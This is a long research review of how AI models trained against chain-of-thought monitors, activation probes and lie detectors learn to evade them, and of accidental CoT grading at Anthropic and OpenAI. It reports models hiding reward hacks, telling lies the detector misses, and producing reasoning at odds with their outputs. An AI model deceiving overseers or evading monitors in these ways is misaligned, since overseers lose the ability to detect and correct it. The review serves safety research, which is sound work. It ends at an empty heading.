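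That monitor cut off the model's reasoning at several points and asked for an immediate answer. An answer that already matched the model's final one counted as suspicious, because a hardcoded value is available before any reasoning. By the end of training, the monitor's median score was zero in all three runs. In the runs where the model hacked, it had learned to open with generic sentences about reading the tests carefully, which delayed the hack until after the points the monitor checked. Zhou and Tao could tell the 16% run from the 94% run only by running the code on tests the model had never seen. Studies of held-out monitors need a check like this too, because otherwise nobody knows which outputs the monitors should have flagged.

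The Aether researchers recommend that a developer who relies on a held-out monitor have some empirical or theoretical reason to expect it to keep working after training. This recommendation is modest enough for the evidence to support. They think developers who train against language model monitors and evaluate with probes, or the other way round, will often be fine, but that it is hard to predict which pairs will fail together. In their runs the damage built up gradually, so a few checks during training are more likely to catch it than one check at the end. But if the developer adjusts training in response to each check, the held-out monitor starts to shape the model and is no longer held out.

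### Probes on a model that has fooled its CoT monitor

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, seems more encouraging for probes. The researchers trained open models with a reward that combined task performance with satisfying a monitor that read the reasoning. The two tasks were MBPP coding, which can be solved honestly, and Largest Island, where only hacking earned the task reward. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and kept hacking. After the models had fooled the monitor, linear probes on the activations at the reasoning tokens still had high recall, meaning they caught a large share of the hacks.

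The Aether probes sometimes got worse and these did not, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Recall counts only the hacks. In the Aether run with the endless reassurances, the probes could have had excellent recall at the end because they flagged everything. A probe that flags 48 of 50 hacks has a recall of 96%, but it is useless if it also flags 47 of 50 honest answers. Recall alone misses this failure, which *d′* detects because it also accounts for false alarms. The workshop abstract gives no false-alarm rate, so we can't rule out this kind of failure.

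The probes also had different inputs. Those in the workshop paper used activations from the model that had done the hacking, which might contain information that never appeared in its text. The Aether probes had only the text, passed through a model that had never been trained to hack. They would therefore miss a hack that left no trace in the text, even though it could still be detectable in the activations of the model that wrote it.

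The workshop researchers also found that hacking made the model's activations during its reasoning diverge from those during its answer, which they describe as a decoupling of representations. If so, a probe that works on one part of a response may fail on the other.

The timing of the probes could matter more than any of these differences. The Aether researchers fixed their probes before training began. It is unclear from the workshop abstract whether its probes were made before or after training, and the two cases would support quite different conclusions.

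### Fixed and refitted probes

Researchers fit a fixed probe to the original model's activations and leave it unchanged while the model trains. Testing it afterwards shows a developer whether a safeguard built before training still works. To make a refitted probe, researchers collect the trained model's activations on examples they have already labelled and fit a new probe to those. If it succeeds, the activations still contain information that separates the two classes. However, this probe did not exist during training, and nobody could have built it without the labels.

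A little geometry shows how the two can disagree. Suppose the average activation on a hack differs from the average on honest code by a vector *δ*. A linear probe with direction *w* sees a gap of

*w · δ* = |*w*| |*δ*| cos *θ*

where *θ* is the angle between them. If training turns *δ* by 60 degrees away from *w* without shortening it, the fixed probe loses half its gap. At 90 degrees it loses all of it and does no better than chance, assuming the classes differ in nothing else. A refitted probe simply points along the new *δ* and works as well as the old one ever did.

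Ordinary training can also weaken monitors, even when it doesn't involve one. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested fixed probes for four properties, including harmful requests and personal data, on updated versions of two open models. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, the probes' AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. In about 14% of cases it ended below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable. Compressing the weights to save memory did almost no harm. Refitting the probes in 42 cases recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

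The damage varied a lot with what the probe was meant to detect. Across all the updates, 57% of the probes for personal data had a large drop, compared with only 8% of the probes for refusals, even though some of the fine-tuning was aimed at refusal behaviour. So training that changes a behaviour does not necessarily break the probe for it.

Fixed and refitted probes also give different results when a model is trained against the probe itself. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models that complied with harmful requests and were then fine-tuned to lower the score of a harmfulness probe. With a fixed probe, the penalty fell to zero because the models' activations crossed the probe's boundary, but the models remained harmful. The paper reports that newly fitted probes could still detect harmfulness.

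When they kept updating the probe during training, harmful compliance did fall. New linear probes on those models had AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. These figures come from existing harmful and harmless completions in a public dataset, so they show that the trained models still represent the difference when reading text they didn't write. This is not quite the same as detecting harm in the models' own text.

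*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes two ways probes can fail after further training. In the first, probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, but a simple linear map between the old and new activations restored them in all nine cases. In the second, which the paper calls representation collapse, the information itself was lost, so freshly trained probes also lost accuracy and no map could restore the old ones.

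| Study | Training pressure | Probes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aether Research | Penalty from one monitor | Fixed | Held-out probes sometimes got worse |
| *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* | Task reward and a CoT monitor | Abstract leaves this open | High recall |
| *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* | The probe's own score | Fixed and refitted | Model evaded the fixed probe, refitted ones worked |
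| Duan | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fixed and refitted | Fixed ones often got worse, refitted ones recovered |

The workshop paper's claims seem to need evidence from both refitted and fixed probes. Refitted probes could establish that the model's representations "retain hack-relevant information." But the paper also claims that those representations are a more robust place to monitor than the CoT. Only fixed probes can support that claim, because it is about a working safeguard.

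Even a successful refitted probe does not settle whether "the model still knows", as *A False Average* (2026) illustrates. In that study, Qwen3-8B acted as a monitor and read other models' hacks, which came with innocent-sounding reasoning. Its own verdicts were barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.57, while a linear probe fitted to its activations on the same material reached 0.94. Most of the advantage depended on the reasoning text, since the probe reached only 0.78 on the actions alone.

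Qwen3-8B had not written these hacks, so it was not concealing its own behaviour. The probe had picked up regularities in the text that the model's verdict did not reflect, and the researchers caution against concluding that the monitor recognised the hacks and then reasoned its way to a different verdict. A probe on the hacking model could also be picking up regularities in the text. Fitting a second probe on a different model that reads the same responses is one way to test this. If the second probe does equally well, the information was in the text, and a better text monitor might have found it.

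The linear map is an attractive compromise for a developer without labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of a model, fitted a map from the new activations to the old, and applied the fixed probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 stale cases in that test. However, none of those models had been trained against a monitor. A map fitted on ordinary prompts corrects for changes that affect those prompts, so it might not correct for a shift in activations that a model had learned to make only while hacking.

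### Why a held-out probe gets worse

Suppose a developer trains a model against a CoT monitor, and a fixed deception probe that was not used in that training then performs badly. This may simply be because the model's behaviour has changed, so the probe's inputs no longer resemble its training data. That probably happened in the Aether control runs.

Or the representations may have drifted. Fine-tuning caused this in Duan's models, and reinforcement learning seems to cause it too. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) broke a model's activations down into a large set of features, only 32 of which are active at a time. By the end of ordinary reinforcement learning, the overlap between the active features and those of the original model had fallen from 1 to about 0.72. The shifts were largest in the last layers, where they were more than four times the size of those in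 the early layers.

Drift also depends on which token the probe reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Probes carried over from the earlier version drifted little on the tokens of a text and more at the position where the model forms its answer. A probe that reads the final token of a response in a late layer is probably the most vulnerable to drift.

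The explanation relevant to the safety question is carried-over obfuscation, in which the model learns to evade the monitor used in the reward and the same method also works against the probe. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) found that evasion learned against one probe also worked against some unseen probes of similar design, but not against probes of other designs.

Before choosing among these, developers can check whether the probe ever worked where they used it. Zhou and Tao's probe separated hacks from honest code with an AUROC of 0.775 when it read the end of the code. Their training software instead applied the probe after an added exchange in which the model confirms that it answered truthfully. There the score was about a billionth from the first recorded step onwards. All three runs ended with at least 95% hacks, much like the run with no monitor. Someone who saw only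 the final score might have wrongly concluded that the model had become honest or had learned to evade the probe.

To separate the explanations, researchers need a control run that trains the same model on the same tasks for the same number of steps, but with only the task reward. It also helps to run the probe on every response twice, once using the activations of the model that wrote it and once using the original model's activations as it reads the same text. If the probe does badly even on the original model's activations, the text must have changed. Any further loss on the trained model's own activations comes from changes inside the model. The numbers below are invented *d′* values for a fixed, held-out probe.

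| Who wrote the responses | Original model reads them | The model that wrote them reads them |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Model trained on the task reward alone | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Model trained on the task reward and a monitor penalty | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The probe has lost 1.5 in the bottom row, 1.1 of it through the text and 0.4 through the model's internals. Training on the task reward alone caused a loss of 0.3 through each, so the monitor penalty is responsible for about 0.8 through the text and only 0.1 through the internals. Without the control run, the developer would attribute the full 1.5 to the penalty. A developer who skipped the second reading might try to repair the probe with a linear map, which would not fix the loss through the text.

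The *d′* of 0.8 could still reflect either hiding or a side effect. The probe's average scores for hacks and for honest answers, from which *d′* is calculated, can show which it is. If hacks now score as less suspicious, the model's way of hiding has carried over to the probe. If honest answers now score as more suspicious, as in the Aether run with the reassurances, the 0.8 is a side effect of added noise.

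The Aether design addresses much of this. Reading everything through a frozen model rules out drift, and subtracting the control runs roughly removes the effect of ordinary training on the text. The remaining difference reflects the penalty's effect on what the model writes, and is evidence of spillover between kinds of monitor. The experiments can't show whether a live probe would do better or worse. Zhou and Tao scored their responses with two readers and found losses by both routes, but the scores did not track how much the models hacked.

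Subtracting a control run also works properly only if the models in both runs hack to a similar extent. A model trained without a penalty can hack without limit, and the Aether researchers think that more hacking made the monitors less effective in their control runs. If training against a strong monitor reduces hacking, the other monitors may look better than in the control runs only because the model hacked less. This could account for some of the apparent benefit of training against deepseek-chat. Comparing checkpoints with equal hacking rates would test this.

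## Training with a lie detector: honesty or evasion

In the Aether Research experiments, the monitor's score went directly into the reward. A developer can also use a detector earlier and less directly, to decide which training examples an expert should review. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this approach in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Depending on the settings, training produced either mostly honest models or models that lied in more than 85% of their answers and evaded the detector.

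SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors) is a method for preference learning, in which a labeller compares two responses to the same prompt and the developer trains the model to write responses more like the preferred one. If the labeller can't tell that a confident answer is false, the training rewards deception. Experts would notice more lies, but they are expensive. In a talk about the work, *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy estimates that a careful check of a single coding transcript could cost thousands of dollars. SOLiD uses a lie detector to choose what the experts check. Both researchers work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation.

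### From flagged responses to a trained model

Cundy and Gleave built a dataset called DolusChat, which has 65,000 examples written by frontier language models. Each example contains background facts, a question, a truthful response and a deceptive one. In one example, the model plays the role of an app that recommended age-inappropriate content to children because of a faulty filter. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful response describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

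The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers train a linear probe on 5% of the pairs, using labels that identify the lie. The probe reads the activations in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of each response.
2. They run the probe on another 90% of the pairs and flag every response that scores above a chosen threshold. The last 5% is for testing.
3. Flagged responses go to an expensive labeller, who prefers the truth. The rest go to a cheap labeller, who prefers lies.
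4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the preferred responses, which gives them a reference model.
5. They train the reference model further on the preferences, with one of two algorithms.

No people did the labelling in step 3. Cundy and Gleave gave a truthful response a value of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1, and they drew each preference at random with

P(truth preferred) = *e*<sup>*R*<sub>truth</sub></sup> / (*e*<sup>*R*<sub>truth</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*R*<sub>lie</sub></sup>)

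By this formula, an undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12%, although the paper reports 5% for the detected lie.

One of the two algorithms in step 5 was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The model doesn't write its own responses during DPO. The other algorithm was GRPO, which the Mitrani experiment also used. Here, the model wrote responses in groups of eight, and a reward model trained on the same preferences scored them.

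Most runs used Llama 3.1 8B, and some used the 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 models. GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' answers to new prompts were deceptive, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

### Accurate and inaccurate detectors

A detector's true positive rate is the share of lies it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of truthful responses it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a response raises both. When Cundy and Gleave raised the false positive rate from 0% to 25%, the true positive rate rose from about 35% to 99.8%. Catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging over 10% of truthful responses.

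With GRPO, the outcome depended heavily on where they set this threshold. These are the deception rates of three trained models on 100 test prompts:

| Algorithm | Detector's true positive rate in training | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original model lied in about 22% of its answers, mostly when the background facts included someone forcing it to lie or when the lie was trivial. Under GRPO, the change from honesty to lying was abrupt. The main text gives the threshold as a true positive rate of roughly 70 to 75%, but an appendix gives about 60% for the same reward model, so the exact threshold is uncertain even for this dataset. Under DPO, deception increased gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

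A short calculation shows when lying pays. If the detector flags a share *q* of a model's lies, the average value of a lie is

2(1 − *q*) − *q* = 2 − 3*q*

Telling the truth always earns 1, so lying pays when *q* is below one third.

| Share of the model's lies that the detector flags | Average value of a lie | Value of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | −0.85 | 1 |
| 70% | −0.10 | 1 |
| 35% | 0.95 | 1 |
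| 10% | 1.70 | 1 |

By this calculation, a model that told lies like those in the dataset would do worse than an honest one at every setting Cundy and Gleave's detector allowed, though only slightly worse at 35%. Yet GRPO produced models that lied even when the detector caught well over half of the dataset's lies. The model could learn to tell the lies that the detector misses. A detector that flags 70% of the lies in DolusChat might flag only 10% of the lies a model tells after training, making those lies worth 1.7 on average.

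GRPO gives the model many chances to find such lies. If two of the eight responses to a prompt are lies, the detector flags 70% of lies independently, and the reward model reproduces its verdicts perfectly, about half of these groups of eight contain at least one undetected lie. If the detector flags 95% of lies, about a tenth do. In a group with six truthful responses, one detected lie and one undetected lie, the average reward is 0.875. Each truthful response has an advantage of 0.125 and the undetected lie has an advantage of 1.125, so the update reinforces the truthful responses slightly and the undetected lie much more.

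Cundy and Gleave attribute DPO's lower deception rates to its lack of exploration. A DPO model sees one fixed pair of responses per prompt and gets no feedback on other lies it might have invented. It can learn that labellers prefer lies more often when the detector is weak, but it struggles to learn which lies the detector misses. By the labelling formula, a model that lied as often as the labellers preferred lies would lie 23% of the time when the detector's true positive rate is 82%. The DPO model's rate of 15% is much closer to this than any rate GRPO produced with a weak detector.

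Even an accurate detector leaves an incentive to lie, since an undetected lie still earns twice the reward of a truthful response. But a more accurate detector gives the reward model fewer undetected lies to learn from. Of the 58,500 deceptive responses in the preference data, about 17,500 get past a detector that catches 70%, and about 2,900 get past one that catches 95%.

To test this explanation, Cundy and Gleave trained a second reward model that saw the assigned values directly instead of inferring them from noisy preferences. As expected, models trained with it needed a more accurate detector before they became honest. But as the detector's true positive rate rose from 70% to 88%, the share of undetected lies that this reward model recognised fell from about 55% to 35%, while the trained models' deception rate fell from about 90% to 25%. They doubt that such a modest difference in recognition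 explains the whole drop in lying.

Developers have a financial reason to try the method anyway. In one of Cundy and Gleave's calculations, 10% of responses are lies and the developer can afford to have experts check about 15% of responses. If the experts check responses at random, they catch about 15% of the lies, and the average reward for a lie is still about 1.5. The same budget can pay for a detector that catches 80% of lies and for experts to review everything it flags, which lowers the average reward to −0.4. This advantage disappears if the model learns to evade the detector.

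### Staying close to an honest model

GRPO training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, called KL regularisation. Instead of maximising the reward *R* alone, the training maximises

*R* − *β* · *D*<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, measures how much the trained model π differs from the reference model π<sub>ref</sub>. It is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under π than under π<sub>ref</sub>. The coefficient *β* sets the strength of the KL penalty, which developers mainly use to keep the text from becoming garbled. In these experiments, π<sub>ref</sub> was the fine-tuned model from step 4, which had not learned to lie at a substantial rate.

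*β* matters because it sets how the penalty trades off against reward. At the optimum of this formula, if one response earns 1 more reward than another, its odds relative to the other are *e*<sup>1/*β*</sup> times what they were in the reference model. Suppose the reference model tells one undetectable lie for every 99 truthful answers, and the lie earns 1 more reward than a truthful answer. The optimal model then lies about 3% of the time with *β* = 1, about 7% with *β* = 0.5, and almost always with *β* = 0.1. Real training stops before the optimum and uses a reward model with its own scale, so these values don't carry over directly.

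The experiments showed the same pattern. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies and *β* below 0.05, around 90% of responses were undetected lies. As *β* increased, deception fell towards zero. With a detector that caught about 91%, *β* had much less effect, presumably because the reward model's training data contained too few undetected lies for it to learn to reward them. In the DPO runs, varying *β* made no significant difference.

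A very weak penalty also made the evasion easier for a human reader to notice. At *β* = 0.001, every response followed one template beginning "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest", whereas at the default of 0.1 the responses were varied and fluent.

KL regularisation only helps if the reference model is honest, because the penalty discourages moving away from even a dishonest one. The penalty also limits how much the model can learn. Cundy and Gleave question whether KL regularisation is practical for frontier models, because developers have been using ever smaller values of *β* to train reasoning models.

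### Scaling to 405 billion parameters

Cundy and Gleave could not predict how the method would work on larger models. Larger models represent deception more clearly, which helps the detector, but they also learn from fewer examples, which could help a reward model learn from the rare lies the detector misses. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), including Cundy and Gleave, tested the method on five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion.

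They confirm the main result that accurate detectors lead to mostly honest models and inaccurate ones to more lying. But deception changed less abruptly with the true positive rate than it had in 2025. Among the many differences between the studies, they think the most likely causes are that they trained the reward model for half as long and adjusted *β* automatically during training to keep the KL divergence near 0.15. Because they held the divergence almost constant, the new runs provide little evidence about how honesty depends on it. They also left out DPO, so the comparison between algorithms still rests on the 2025 experiments.

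When the detector's true positive rate was 99%, the share of responses that were undetected lies fell from 34% in the Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in the one with 405 billion. The decline was statistically robust for true positive rates of 80% and above, even excluding the largest model, for which the researchers had the resources for only one run.

This does not necessarily mean that larger models are worse at evading detectors. Before this training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%. Small models often invent details, which the judge can count as deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the reference model's deception rate predicted the final deception rate about as well as the reward model's preference for undetected lies did. With less accurate detectors, that preference grew stronger as the models got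 larger, but the larger models' more honest starting point compensated for it.

The measure also overstates how common evasion was. To compare runs, the researchers counted a lie as detected only if it scored above 0.999, whatever threshold they had used in training. A detector set to catch 99% of lies has a much lower threshold, so it would have flagged some of the lies counted as undetected in the 14% figure.

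### Which lies the detector catches

Cundy and Gleave recommend a true positive rate above 90% "on relevant distributions". The qualification matters because a detector can reach 90% on one set of lies and do much worse on another.

One problem is false alarms. When Hollinsworth and colleagues set the detector to catch 90% of lies, it wrongly flagged 0.3% of truthful Llama responses and 1.9% of truthful Qwen responses. When they trained detectors on other datasets and applied them to DolusChat at the same true positive rate, the false positive rate rose to between 3.7% and 14% for Llama and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. At the top of Qwen's range, a developer would have to send two thirds of truthful responses to experts and would save very little. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also lower the true positive rate and could push it into the range where GRPO taught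 models to lie.

A cheaper variant, SOLiD-Defer, avoids the experts by giving every flagged response a value of −1, truthful or not. Cundy and Gleave worried that penalizing truthful responses would teach the model about the detector, and one of their models lied more at a true positive rate of 95%. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not reproduce this, even with a detector that wrongly flagged about half of truthful responses. They hypothesize that the errors did so little harm because plainly honest answers may still have earned more on average than ambiguous ones.

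A more serious problem is that most of the lies used to measure the true positive rate were written on request. Hollinsworth and colleagues usually instructed the models to deceive in order to get lies in the models' own words, but the models sometimes gave deceptive answers without that instruction. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly. At the researchers' threshold, however, it flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model.

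These lies were subtle, and some barely qualify as lies. In one, a logistics system is asked about the safety of its shipments and admits that explosives got past its checkpoint, in nearly the same words as the truthful answer. The researchers therefore don't take the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken. But we would also expect a model rewarded for pleasing a labeller to use selective framing and omission. If a developer's model mostly lies in this way, the *q* in the reward calculation could be close to 0.1 from the start, and a detector that catches 99% of the lies in its test set would offer little protection.

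### Evasion through wording

In both studies, the detector reads the activations of the original model, not those of the model being trained. To label the dataset, the researchers run its responses through the original model and apply the detector there. During GRPO, only the reward model scores the new responses, and it reads their text. The researchers then evaluate the trained model by running its answers through the original model and applying the detector again. The Aether probes worked in a similar way.

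This design removes any direct reward for hiding a lie internally. A model that changed its activations but wrote the same words would get the same reward and the same detector score. The design also rules out the ordinary drift that makes fixed probes outdated. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention a related 2026 study that put deception probes directly into the reinforcement learning loop and found that models could learn to obfuscate unless the KL regularisation or the probe penalty was strong enough.

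Cundy and Gleave show that the model can still evade the detector by changing what it writes. In one test case, a visitor to a virtual museum asks whether anyone has verified the environmental achievements in an exhibit, which are fabricated. The detector gave a plain lie a score above 0.9999. Cundy and Gleave then wrote a lie using words common in truthful responses, such as "unfortunately", which scored 0.07. A GRPO-trained model replied that the goals were part of the company's "verified corporate strategies" and needed no independent verification, which scored 0.0006.

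Nearly all the lies from the model trained with the 57% detector scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught those lies but raised more false alarms. As in the Aether experiments, the model had moved its scores past the cut-off without making lies and truths indistinguishable.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also checked whether reading the original model's activations had made their results look better than they were. For the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, they fitted new probes to the trained models' own activations and measured almost the same rates of undetected deception. But they fitted these probes on the same kind of dataset as before. A probe fitted on labelled examples of a model's own evasive lies might do better, as the refitted probes in other studies did.

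Neither study measures whether the training damages other safeguards. The models wrote no chain of thought, so there was no chain-of-thought monitor to degrade. Cundy and Gleave recommend held-out monitoring to check whether a model has adapted to its detector, but they did not train against one detector and then test a different kind. Wording that misleads a probe on the original model could also mislead an output monitor. A probe on the trained model's live activations could still become outdated.

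The later study contains one accidental test of an output monitor. Both studies used GPT-4o as the judge, but Hollinsworth and colleagues gave it a stricter prompt that covers lies of omission. They compared the old and new prompts on 200 answers from the original 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 200 from a version trained with a 70% detector. For the original model, GPT-4o found lies in 23.5% of answers with the old prompt and 30% with the new one. For the trained model, the figures were 57.5% and 74%. The two prompts led to different verdicts on 33 of the trained model's answers. A human checked these without seeing either verdict and judged 28 of them deceptive. The trained model had learned to play down problems and steer the conversation towards good news, which GPT-4o often accepted as truthful under the old prompt.

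Most of the increase comes from the model lying more often, although it looks like evasion spreading from a probe to a language-model judge. If the verdicts on which both prompts agreed are correct, the old prompt missed about 20% of the trained model's lies. Based on the human labels, it missed between 8% and 18% of the original model's lies. We can't tell from comparing one trained model with one original whether the judge became less sensitive or hardly changed.

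## Reasoning accidentally graded in training at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the experiments described so far, researchers put a monitor into training on purpose, usually with small models. Anthropic and OpenAI have each done something similar by accident, with models they later released. Part of the system that scored those models' attempts had access to their chains of thought. These models are much larger than the ones in the experiments and were trained for much longer, so the incidents show more directly what can go wrong in practice. But the incidents are also harder to interpret, because researchers seldom have an unaffected version of the same model for comparison.

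### Opus 4 and METR's questions

The first known case concerns Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. In a pilot report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, Anthropic (2025) disclosed that training had put some pressure on the written reasoning of Opus 4 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. This had probably discouraged both models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. Anthropic had no strict policy against such pressure at the time.

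METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that the model had received no negative reward directly for reasoning about scheming, deception, reward hacking or other misbehaviour. Anthropic first replied that the training pressure on the CoT was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic blames internal miscommunication that became clear only through METR's questions. It says it moved away from this training practice with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

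The correction mattered because Anthropic's argument relied on the CoT. Anthropic thought Opus 4 was very unlikely to be hiding a deceptive motive, because to do so effectively it would have to work out how without writing down its reasoning. METR objected that a model may not need to write about its goals to avoid revealing them. Reinforcement learning could teach it not to mention them, especially if training had penalised mentioning them.

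METR also questioned Anthropic's evidence about reward hacking. During training, the mentions of hacking that Anthropic detected in the CoT fell at the same rate as the hacks it detected in the code. Anthropic argued that mentions would have fallen faster if the model had been learning to hide its hacks. METR did not think this was obvious, because both counts would also fall together if the model kept hacking but learned to disguise hacks in its code at the same pace as it learned to stop mentioning them. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was very low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited.

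### The error that exposed 8% of episodes

In December 2025, Anthropic amended the Claude Opus 4.5 system card to clarify that it had continued to refrain from training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). A technical error then exposed some of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning to the reward signal. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the error involved less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood thinks even this could plausibly have affected the model's behaviour, because the end of training may be particularly influential.

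A much larger error became public in April 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only a small set of outside customers could use. Anthropic trains its models in many environments, which combine tasks with code that scores the model's attempts. In a number of these environments, a technical error gave the reward code access to the CoT. The error affected about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task), which involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks.

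The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Commenters on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, citing Anthropic's system cards, say that it also affected 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7 and that it affected Opus 4.8 much less.

Anthropic mentions another exception to its practice. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned to imitate transcripts from previous models, some of which had passed through filters that had access to the CoT. Such filtering determines which reasoning a model learns to imitate, even though it gives no reward.

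### Exposure and pressure

Letting reward code read the CoT puts direct pressure on the reasoning only if the score depends on what the reasoning contains. Write the reward as *R*(*c*, *y*), where *c* is the reasoning and *y* is everything else the model produced. If

*R*(*c*, *y*) = *R*(*c*′, *y*)

for every alternative piece of reasoning *c*′, the model gains nothing directly by changing its CoT, even though the code received it. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total is probably like this.

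One reader of the Redwood post argued that Anthropic's error must have been harmless because office work and computer use are scored on whether the model completed the task. Others replied that a language model scoring the attempt could easily penalise a stated intention to cheat, even if its instructions mentioned only task completion. Anthropic says that in some cases the code that saw the reasoning included preference models, a kind of reward model, which supports the replies at least for those cases. The reasoning was visible in 8% of episodes, and the share in which it changed the reward could be anywhere below that.

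Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets, and its tests of secret-keeping gave mixed results. In SHADE-Arena, a model must complete a secret side task alongside its main task without giving itself away. In attempts with long CoTs, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. On a similar private test, it did slightly better or slightly worse than Opus, depending on the setting. It was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret through long conversations.

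These tests can't isolate the error's effect. Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessors, and a more capable model might control its CoT better even without the error. Opus 4.6 would be the natural comparison, but its training had the same error.

*excerpts and notes on mythos model card* describes another system card result that looks more alarming, from a test in which models could continue an attempt to compromise research. When they did continue, Mythos Preview's reasoning was at odds with its output in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. All three models had their reasoning accidentally graded in training, so that error alone is a poor explanation for the difference. It might still have contributed, for example if more capable models learn more from the same training pressure.

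Anthropic also replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved the problems just as well. This suggests that the model wasn't encoding hidden meaning in its choice of words, at least in mathematics. But a penalty on incriminating reasoning would be most likely to teach a model to leave things out, and the test provides little evidence about that, because a paraphrase would leave out the same things.

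Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 provide the closest thing to a comparison between high and low exposure. According to a reader of the Redwood post, the large reduction in exposure from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had no significant effect on stealth in SHADE-Arena or on tests of monitorability, and Opus 4.8 was less able to control its CoT than any recent Anthropic model. The lack of a significant effect is mildly reassuring about the higher exposure. The weaker control is what one would expect if exposure had been teaching models to control their CoT. But the two models presumably differ in many other ways, and a single comparison can't settle the question.

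### OpenAI's scan and its evidence

In its post about Anthropic, Redwood applauded OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' CoTs free of such pressure, citing how openly those models described their intentions to misbehave. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake as Anthropic.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account of what happened. OpenAI uses language models called graders to read a record of the model's attempt (a trajectory) and produce a score that helps determine the reward. Some graders had received the CoT as part of this record. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, such graders scored 1.5% of the trajectories. Other models, including GPT-5.4 Instant, were also affected. OpenAI discovered the problem by scanning earlier training runs with a new system that automatically detects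 training on the CoT.

The reported doses are easier to compare side by side:

| Model | What happened | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 | Training put some pressure on the reasoning | Not public |
| Opus 4.6 | Separate error near the end of training | Under 0.01% of samples |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Reward code could see the CoT | About 8% of episodes |
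| Opus 4.7 | Same error | 7.8% of episodes |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Language-model graders could see the CoT | 1.5% of trajectories |

Anthropic's larger percentage doesn't necessarily mean more pressure on the reasoning. Some of its 8% may have involved code that didn't use the reasoning, while all of OpenAI's 1.5% involved a language model that read it.

OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. It compared scores from graders that could see the CoT with scores from graders that could not. The two kinds agreed about as often as two CoT-blind graders with slightly different prompts. If seeing the CoT had changed the scores much, the two kinds should have agreed less often.

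OpenAI also tracked a published measure of monitorability through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found the score unaffected, but it did not rerun training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Finally, OpenAI ran separate experiments on how much CoT grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one of them affected more samples than the accident had in any released model, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The training in these experiments did not change the CoT properties OpenAI studied, such as how confident the reasoning sounds.

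### How a disclosure can vanish while the score stays flat

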